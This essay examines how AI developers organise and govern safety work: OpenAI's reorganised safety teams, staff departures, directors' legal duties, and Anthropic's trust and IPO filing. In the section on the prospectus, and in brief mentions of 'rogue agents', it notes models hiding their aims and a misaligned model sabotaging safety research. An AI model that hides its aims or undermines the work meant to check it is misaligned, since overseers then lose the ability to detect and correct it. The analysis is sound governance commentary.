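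It has been clearer who is responsible for product safety. Lilian Weng led safety systems until 2024, Johannes Heidecke took over that year, and Saachi Jain replaced him in July 2026. The closest thing to a successor for AGI Readiness is the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which has its own budget but is outside the company.

### Safety moves into research

Heidecke left after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

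Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. If that was the real reason, internal roles aren't a wholly separate explanation, because they changed partly in response to the race between developers. The merger could still help, because safety researchers who see a model during training can ask for changes while they are easy to make, rather than first seeing it a week before launch, when they can only object.

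### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI's Preparedness team went through several leaders. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another job in the summer of 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in early 2025 to become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams.

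Obsolete asked OpenAI about this in April 2025. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, handled all the governance. The group's chair would change every year to balance experience with fresh views. However, a former employee wrote, "I could never really tell what we had promised", and was also unsure who was working on it. This is one person's memory, but it is a good description of work without a clear owner.

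OpenAI had also cut safety testing from months to days, according to a Financial Times report that month. A company spokesperson replied that its practices were still rigorous and suggested that the criticism was unfair. Faster testing isn't always worse, since automated tests can do in hours what used to take weeks. At the end of 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, so it evidently still saw a need for one.

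In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team preparing for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. The company presented this as streamlining ahead of a share listing. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

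OpenAI then denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

Both sides accept that senior staff in different teams each look after one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI replied that seeing the whole picture is the job of Jain, who is also responsible for the safety of every product. Whether she can spot a danger that falls between biology and cyber depends on how much time and how many staff she has for it, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed either.

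Under the new arrangement, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September after the model failed the company's own safety tests. It also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The cancellation is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch without a separate safety organisation. It is weaker evidence that they would do so in ordinary circumstances, because by then state attorneys general were asking questions and OpenAI had told more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Both decisions also concerned OpenAI's own models, where a merged safety team ought to be strongest.

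### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that same week. In an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company's culture was broken. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches.

Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing models and then fixing whatever went wrong. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping planes or reactors safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects these passages.

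Robinson described his colleagues as smart people who worked hard and tried to make good choices, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). He said he hadn't stayed to fight for bigger changes because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider any. This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would predict. Staff write the launch report first because it has a deadline and a reader, and redesigning the company's approach to safety has neither.

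OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He added that it was tightening security in its testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier. The cancelled launch supports his first claim, but his reply doesn't address Robinson's complaint about hurry. None of the measures protects people from another developer's model, though Robinson's essay was also mainly about how OpenAI runs its own systems. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

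### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google made a similar change in April 2024, when it moved its responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Google DeepMind also kept a dedicated team for the dangers of very capable AI. In a summary of its work that August, the team's leaders wrote that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year, so it had nearly doubled. Over roughly the same months, the number of OpenAI staff working on such dangers fell from about 30 to 16, by former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's count in Fortune (2024).

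Profit and competition can't fully explain the difference, because both companies were racing to build the same technology and Google's shareholders expected a profit at least as much as OpenAI's investors did. Leadership, internal politics or Google's existing wealth might explain the rest. Google's team grew, but it didn't gain control over launches. In spring 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which Obsolete describes as a breach of its voluntary commitments.

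Microsoft's ethics and society team had no veto over products, and the company cut it while hurrying to release new AI models. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles and had about 30 members in 2020. According to Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. An executive told the team that there was great pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, but lost the team that helped engineers follow them.

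Anthropic gives one person more formal authority. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. In October 2024, the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the responsible scaling officer. Kaplan is unlikely to lack influence in the way the Superalignment team did after Sutskever lost power. But he is also responsible for the research that makes Claude more capable, so he faces the conflict between safety and capability in his own job.

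Anthropic also placed its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, in its policy division instead of a product group. A policy division suits broad safety work better because its job includes telling governments and the public what is coming. The placement also makes the team useful for publicity.

Unhappy safety staff have left Anthropic as well. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. Coxon left in September. Anthropic has changed its safety teams less visibly than OpenAI, but the public knows little about how either company divides its safety budget.

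### Spread out or separate?

Developers have good arguments for putting safety staff among the people who build models. Safety staff who work there learn about problems earlier, understand the system better and can fix a fault instead of writing a report about it. Other staff can come to avoid a separate safety team, and engineers may stop thinking about safety because it is someone else's job. Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out in 2024 that merging OpenAI's Superalignment team into other teams was in line with what DeepMind and Meta had recently done. The companies could have independently found a better arrangement, or they could all have been under the same pressure to release products.

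The argument for a separate safety team is that its members don't answer to anyone who has to meet a launch date. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, the investigation board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of its damaged wing, and managers had refused. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

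Banks provide some statistical evidence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk managers, using signs such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk managers, so the study doesn't prove that the managers caused the better results. A bank's risk managers also work to protect the bank itself, so the result doesn't suggest that they would spend its money protecting people outside it.

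A company can combine arrangements. It could place safety engineers in product teams but have them report to a safety chief who can block a launch, giving them both the knowledge and the independence. For product safety, this looks better than either extreme. However, it is expensive, and engineers with two bosses tend to listen to the one who decides their pay.

The case for a separate team is much stronger for broad safety work, such as improving a hospital's backups, because it doesn't involve changing the model. The main benefit of sitting among the model builders is being able to change the model, so staff who do broad safety work inside a product team would give up their independence and get little in return. They need a budget that a product manager can't take back and a director whose success doesn't depend on launches. A secure budget matters more than a veto, though a veto would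 also help.

### What departures can prove

Resignations are quite good evidence about particular facts inside a developer, because other people can check them. Leike complained that his team was short of computing power, and Kahn found several other people who confirmed it. General claims about culture are worth less, however sincere, because they are harder to check.

People who leave a company aren't a random sample of its employees. Hyperdimensional argues that people such as Leike had just lost an internal power struggle, and doubts their credibility. This judgment is too harsh when others confirm their story, but satisfied colleagues rarely write essays. Robinson also acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

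A departing employee's silence is no more reliable as evidence. Until 2024, OpenAI employees who left risked losing their shares if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. An employee who left quietly before then may have been content, or may have needed the money. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though the shares he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but not that he was right.

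Safety departures need to be compared with OpenAI's usual turnover. Of 29 OpenAI authors on four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote, only five were still at the company in October 2024, according to Obsolete, a loss of roughly 30% a year. Kokotajlo's count implies a loss of 47% within months, which is high even for OpenAI. The 2026 departures are harder to interpret because the executives in charge of revenue and special projects left around the same time as the safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists both groups.

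Even the reason for a single exit may be disputed. CNN (2026) reported that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow sexual content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". People outside the company cannot tell from this case whether OpenAI punishes dissent.

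Safety work may also continue elsewhere after someone leaves. Leike and John Schulman, who had led alignment at OpenAI, both went to Anthropic, another developer. Brundage left to work on AI policy in the non-profit sector, where he could publish freely and deal with problems that affect the whole industry. Someone who cares most about people outside the company may well do more for them by leaving. But each time such a person leaves, the company has one fewer employee who might suggest paying for a hospital's backups.

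## How far can a company's stated purpose be stretched?

When an employee suggests paying for a hospital's backups, a colleague may object that directors have a legal duty to maximise profit, as critics of big companies often claim. If that were true, the law would explain why developers do so little for outsiders, and staff who wanted to do more would be asking their directors to break the law.

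American judges let directors spend a good deal of a company's money on people other than its shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen a legal form that lets their directors spend more. But almost nobody can make directors use this freedom.

### Do directors have to maximise profit?

American courts review most directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. A challenger has to show that one of these conditions wasn't met, and showing that the decision lost money isn't enough.

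A baseball case from 1968 shows how much the rule allows. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs, refused to install floodlights, although every other major-league team had them. A shareholder sued, complaining that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood and the tradition of daytime baseball than about ticket sales. An Illinois court dismissed the case, pointing out that a run-down neighbourhood might hurt the team as well.

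People who believe in a duty to maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford's company had more than $50 million in cash and bonds, but he stopped paying special dividends so that he could build a new factory and cut the price of his cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Ford testified that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. Michigan's Supreme Court said that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford's company to pay about $19 million in dividends.

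The same judges let Ford build the factory because they didn't consider themselves business experts. His mistake was presenting the plan as a gift to the public. If he had testified that cheaper cars would win customers, he might well have kept the $19 million too.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is closer to the present law, since it comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. The founders of Craigslist ran the classified-advertising site largely as a community service and charged for few of its ads. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had started a competing site. To keep eBay from taking control, the founders adopted a "poison pill", which would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. The judge struck down the pill because the founders had openly used it to protect a culture that put the community ahead of shareholders' wealth, but he didn't order Craigslist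 to charge more for its ads.

In both cases, courts punished directors for admitting that shareholders' interests came second. But a director of Meta could justify spending $1 billion on hospital security by arguing that a catastrophic attack would bring harsh regulation of every AI company. Judges would be very unlikely to interfere, even if the director's main concern was the patients.

Companies can also make outright gifts. In 1969, a Delaware court upheld a gift of shares worth $528,000 and treated the limit on tax-deductible corporate giving as a guide to what was reasonable. That limit is now 10% of taxable income, so a company with $10 billion of taxable income could give away $1 billion a year and stay within the guide.

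The duty to get the most for shareholders is much stricter when a company sells itself. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Musk's offer to buy the company merely because they distrusted him with a public forum, since the offer was far above what their advisers thought Twitter was worth.

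Shareholders can also press for profit without going to court, by selling their shares or voting directors out. This pressure is weaker at the large listed developers than at most companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet. If these three wanted to spend more on protecting strangers, other shareholders could do little to stop them.

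### What a public benefit corporation adds

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies incorporate as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. A director can therefore say openly that a decision gives up some profit for the public's benefit. Similar statements hurt Ford and the founders of Craigslist in court.

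The statute also protects directors who get the balance wrong. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that a director has done enough if the decision was informed and disinterested, and wasn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In July 2026, a judge applied this test for the first time to the sale of control of a public benefit corporation.

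The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students and had run short of money. Two of its lenders proposed new financing on terms that could eventually give them 85% of the company. A committee of independent directors accepted the offer. Other shareholders sued, arguing among other things that the committee's financial adviser hadn't looked seriously for a better deal.

The judge dismissed the case. He reasoned that the duty to get the highest price doesn't fit a law that tells directors to balance several interests. The shareholders had also complained only about their own money, but to show that the committee was uninformed, they needed facts about all three interests, including those of the people affected and the public benefit. They also hadn't tried to argue that the deal was waste, meaning a bargain so one-sided that no reasonable person would accept it.

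An investor who objected to Anthropic's spending on hospitals would face the same obstacles. Suppose the directors studied the hospitals' needs, considered the effect on the business and approved $1 billion. The company's stated purpose would plainly cover the spending. The investor would also find it hard to call $1 billion a waste at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so the practical limit is how much the company can afford.

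But directors who spend nothing can pass the test just as easily. If they study the same proposal and decide that the money would do more good in research on Claude, their decision is also informed and disinterested.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

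| Company | Holding needed to sue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted and valued at over $850 billion | 2% | $17 billion |
| Anthropic before it listed, if valued at $1.5 trillion | 2% | $30 billion |
| Anthropic since it listed | $2 million in shares | $2 million |

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 therefore made it far easier to take the company to court over its purpose. At $74 a share, the middle of Anthropic's announced price range, $2 million buys about 27,000 shares. A charity or a large hospital could buy that many, but it would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that their decision was absurd.

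A hospital that owns no shares in the company can't enforce this law. The directors must consider the hospital's interests, but under the statute that doesn't create a duty to the hospital. They must also report on the public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders.

The law therefore lets directors spend almost any amount the company can afford on broad safety, but gives others almost no way to force them to spend anything. So the law can't be the reason developers do so little. Google, a conventional company, also promised outside open-source foundations far more than Anthropic's Project Glasswing donated, when it should have been the least generous if legal form mattered greatly.

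### Two readings of "benefit humanity"

The wording of a company's purpose could still influence what its leaders want to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised theirs.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI's launch announcement | To benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, with a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity |
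| 2023 | OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return |
| 2025 | OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| 2021 | Anthropic's founding certificate | To develop AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" |
| 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | To develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" |

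OpenAI's latest tax wording omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The first omission may matter less than it seems, since an AI that harmed people on a large scale would hardly benefit all of humanity. The second is a more definite change, because OpenAI now has investors who expect a return. Anthropic has kept the word "responsibly" and added "long-term". The addition gave its directors more room to accept losses now for the sake of later safety, but also to accept risks now for the sake of later benefits.

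None of these versions mentions other developers' models or any particular danger, but a director could reasonably argue that benefiting humanity includes protecting a hospital from an attack that uses a rival's AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Doing so would be one of the most expensive kinds of broad safety work.

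In the same charter, OpenAI also made the opposite argument, that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AI's impact on society. On this view, money spent on a bigger model also serves humanity, because a company that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. Anthropic similarly argues that a careful developer shouldn't leave the lead to careless ones.

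A company that leads in AI can use its position to help outsiders. Anthropic could give banks and software companies access to a strong flaw-finding model only because it had built one. But this argument for staying ahead has no natural stopping point, since a larger lead always brings a little more influence. A director who accepts it without limit will approve every request for computing power and put off the hospital until the AI race is over.

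*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than their competitors has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that made this necessary. So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. He doesn't claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral. By his argument, a company that leads for humanity's sake should be spending a good part of what the lead earns on making the race less dangerous, which can be checked in its accounts.

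In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic is a fiercer competitor because its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. People who think they are protecting humanity may well feel fewer scruples about beating a rival than people who know they only want its customers. This is a claim about psychology, though, and the same belief could make them more willing to accept a loss.

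Anthropic has published its own account of what the purpose covers. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals. The first is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and the second is to make safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". The remaining three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. In her foreword Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, lists evidence of progress:

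- People defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.
- The World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time it takes to write a report on an Ebola outbreak from as much as a day to under an hour.
- A team in Burkina Faso used dashboards that Claude had built to spot a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.
- A German software engineer finally built a fan-made addition to the game *World of Warcraft*.

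The first example is broad safety work by any definition, while the last is only a satisfied customer. If a purpose can include both, a company can report success every year without doing anything that conflicts with sales. Anthropic deserves some credit for promising a report every year when the law requires one every two years. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that its disclosures describe effort rather than results. His essay, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), proposes a second document about the risks to everyone else.

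How Anthropic defines public benefit will also affect how a great deal of money is spent. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has put about 846.8 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At $74 a share they would be worth about $63 billion, more than 15,000 times Glasswing's cash donations. The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their own shares. If a tenth of the fund went to resilience, Anthropic would become one of the world's largest supporters of broad safety work, but it would keep its word equally well by spending the whole fund on medical research.

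### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

A company's purpose matters more if someone has the power to enforce it. In November 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit had that power, because they controlled the business and did not answer to shareholders. On 17 November four of them fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. In their letter to the board, employees complained that the directors had said the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

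That phrase about the mission stretches the purpose about as far as it can go. It is also a reasonable reading of OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing in some circumstances. The employees evidently read the same charter differently.

The firing is weak evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Staff might have been more patient with directors who had shown them an alarming test result. But the episode is good evidence that legal control gives directors little power when the staff can leave together and a rich partner will hire them. Directors who wanted to give up a lot of revenue for safety would need enough of their employees to agree.

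### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's directors couldn't turn the charity into an ordinary company on their own, because attorneys general supervise charities and their assets on the public's behalf. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its offices in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general to accept its plans. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that under an earlier proposal, the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants and had little control over the business.

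The version that took effect in October 2025 is stronger. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, directors of the business must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general obtained this condition, which goes further than the public benefit statute.

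Formally, OpenAI's directors no longer have to balance safety against profit, but most release decisions don't start with them. The company's Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a stand-in decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the board's safety committee has to notice a problem and step in. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 didn't test the committee's power to stop a model that passes OpenAI's own tests, because Astra had failed them.

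Aprill adds that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, also serves only on that board and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

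If the foundation's directors fail in their duty, the attorneys general can act against them, but the public generally can't. Elon Musk tried to show that a donor can. He helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and later started a competing AI company. In 2024 he sued, accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose for private gain. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, and in January 2026 she decided that a jury should hear the case. More than a year after OpenAI completed the restructuring, the lawsuit had not undone it, and the foundation and the public benefit corporation were still in place.

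Musk's case was mainly about who should profit from OpenAI, so even a complete win would not have given a hospital any claim on the company. The attorneys general's conditions let the foundation stop OpenAI from releasing something dangerous, but they include no duty to protect people from anyone else's model. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, it called the company a public nuisance, an accusation it could make against any business, whatever its stated purpose.

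### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a parent charity. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose most of its directors through a special class of share.

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with no other general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
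| A | The public, investors, founders and staff | At most 49.9% of the same vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Four of the seven directors could dismiss a chief executive or refuse to approve a budget. However, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that a director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, so the delay suggests that they weren't expecting a conflict.

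The trustees' backgrounds also affect how they will use their power. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This may help with broad safety work such as hospital backups, which are closer to Shah's field than to a machine-learning researcher's. It is more worrying if the trustees have to judge whether a new model is hiding its intentions.

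The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

Anthropic never made the trust's power absolute. When it introduced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it kept the details private until it published the trust agreement with its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the new arrangement as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' special votes presumably exist partly for this purpose. An employee who joins a competitor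 loses those votes, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

This gives the staff a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. They could protect a cautious trust by refusing to side with impatient founders, or they could help the founders remove trustees who wanted to hold back a profitable model. Many employees own shares whose value depends on growth, but many also joined because they worry about AI, so it is hard to guess how they would vote.

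The founders' control lasts as long as at least three of them stay in their joint company. The special share keeps its 50.1% however many ordinary shares they give away, so their control doesn't depend on their wealth. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the share follows the public's votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once too few founders remain and the share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows hostile takeovers.

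Outside investors therefore have very little say through their votes, but more through their contracts. By Rijo's account, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, although Anthropic has blacked out the targets. If the company held back a model for six months and missed a target, it might lose money it needs for computing. It also has to pay for computing it has already ordered, a total of $895.4 billion according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Trustees and founders cannot cancel these bills by a vote, and the bills probably restrict what Anthropic can afford to do for safety more than anything in Delaware law does.

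### What Anthropic told its investors

*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), an NPR article, quotes critics who expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to putting safety ahead of commercial success. Anthropic is more careful on the first page of its prospectus, where it tells investors that it must "balance" their financial interests with those of the people it affects and with its public purpose. This puts the mission alongside profit rather than above it, and leaves the directors to decide which takes priority in each case.

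Anthropic is blunter about control, warning that ordinary shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of a vote. A shareholder who dislikes a decision to delay a model can do little except sell the shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to humanity. Anthropic could afford a lower price, since Reuters still expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

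The warnings about AI itself are unusual for a company selling shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It gives several reasons:

- Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without anyone directing them.
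- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it.
- Models have become better at hiding their aims, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.
- After a catastrophe, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm.

The last point is the judgment-proof problem in the company's own words.

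Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine, as if it wanted both a grand mission and the reputation of a normal company. He also reports that the central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The filing therefore presents recursive self-improvement to investors as both the way to win and a source of risk.

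Safety is also part of what Anthropic sells. It describes its legal form on the cover as "consistent with our commitment" to safe and responsible AI. A bank choosing between chatbots may well prefer the one from the company most concerned about safety.

Critics reply that none of this binds the company. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and ABC News notes that the words had no legal force. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic, in its 69,800 words on risk, treats harm to the public as a possible cost to shareholders. People who lose their jobs, or whose hospital closes for a week, appear in the document only as potential sources of lawsuits or bad publicity.

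Frank warnings in a prospectus are a good answer to part of this criticism, because they make restraint safer for directors. Suppose Anthropic's directors hold back a model and the share price falls by a fifth. Investors who bought at the listing may sue, claiming that the prospectus misled them. If the company had warned them that it had to balance profit against its purpose and that shareholders would have no control, the lawsuit would be much harder to win.

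The warnings in the prospectus protect reckless directors nearly as well as cautious ones. If the directors release the model and it causes a disaster, the company will have warned investors about that risk too. Shareholders would find it difficult to complain about either decision, so the choice remains with the directors and the founders.

People who don't own shares never agreed to these warnings, and they could use the document as evidence in a lawsuit. A hospital suing Anthropic over an attack would need to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and Anthropic has now described infrastructure attacks in a public filing. Anthropic also lists, as a risk for investors, that its own statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

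## Do developers think it is someone else's job?

The law allows an AI developer's directors to pay for a hospital's backups, and the richest developers could easily afford to. Directors may still decline because they sincerely think the job belongs to someone else. They might believe that a private company has no right to decide how society protects itself, or that hospitals and governments would do the work better. They might also believe that the danger is too small to need much extra work.

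Any of these beliefs could be correct, and all of them save the company money. The policies a developer supports are some evidence of whether it means what it says. If it thinks the state should protect hospitals, it ought to support the laws and budgets that would let the state do so.

### The right to decide

If a developer gave $1 billion to protect hospitals, someone would have to choose which hospitals came first. Voters can't remove a chief executive who chooses badly, as they can a government. Hospitals that relied on the developer's model for their defence would also be vulnerable if the company later raised the price or withdrew the model. The same worry about private control came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

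Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes a version of this argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He objects that the leading developers largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks. He calls this "private governance" and wants democratically accountable standards and independent checks to replace it. In 2023, Sam Altman told senators that regulating AI was "essential" and suggested licences for the most capable systems.

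Some of the industry's critics agree that it is someone else's job. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and wants much stricter limits on AI, said that companies "shouldn't even have to answer" questions about AI that affect all of society. *Asking Big Tech to police AI* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he compared them to oil companies, which he doesn't consider responsible for solving climate change. He thinks governments should stop oil companies from causing it, or at least make them pay to clean up.

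These are good reasons for a developer not to run society's defences, but it could still pay for them by giving money to a public agency or an independent charity and taking no part in choosing who benefits. Even then, a charity that hoped for another grant might hesitate to criticise the company. A compulsory levy on all developers would avoid that problem, so anyone who takes the argument from authority seriously has reason to ask for one.

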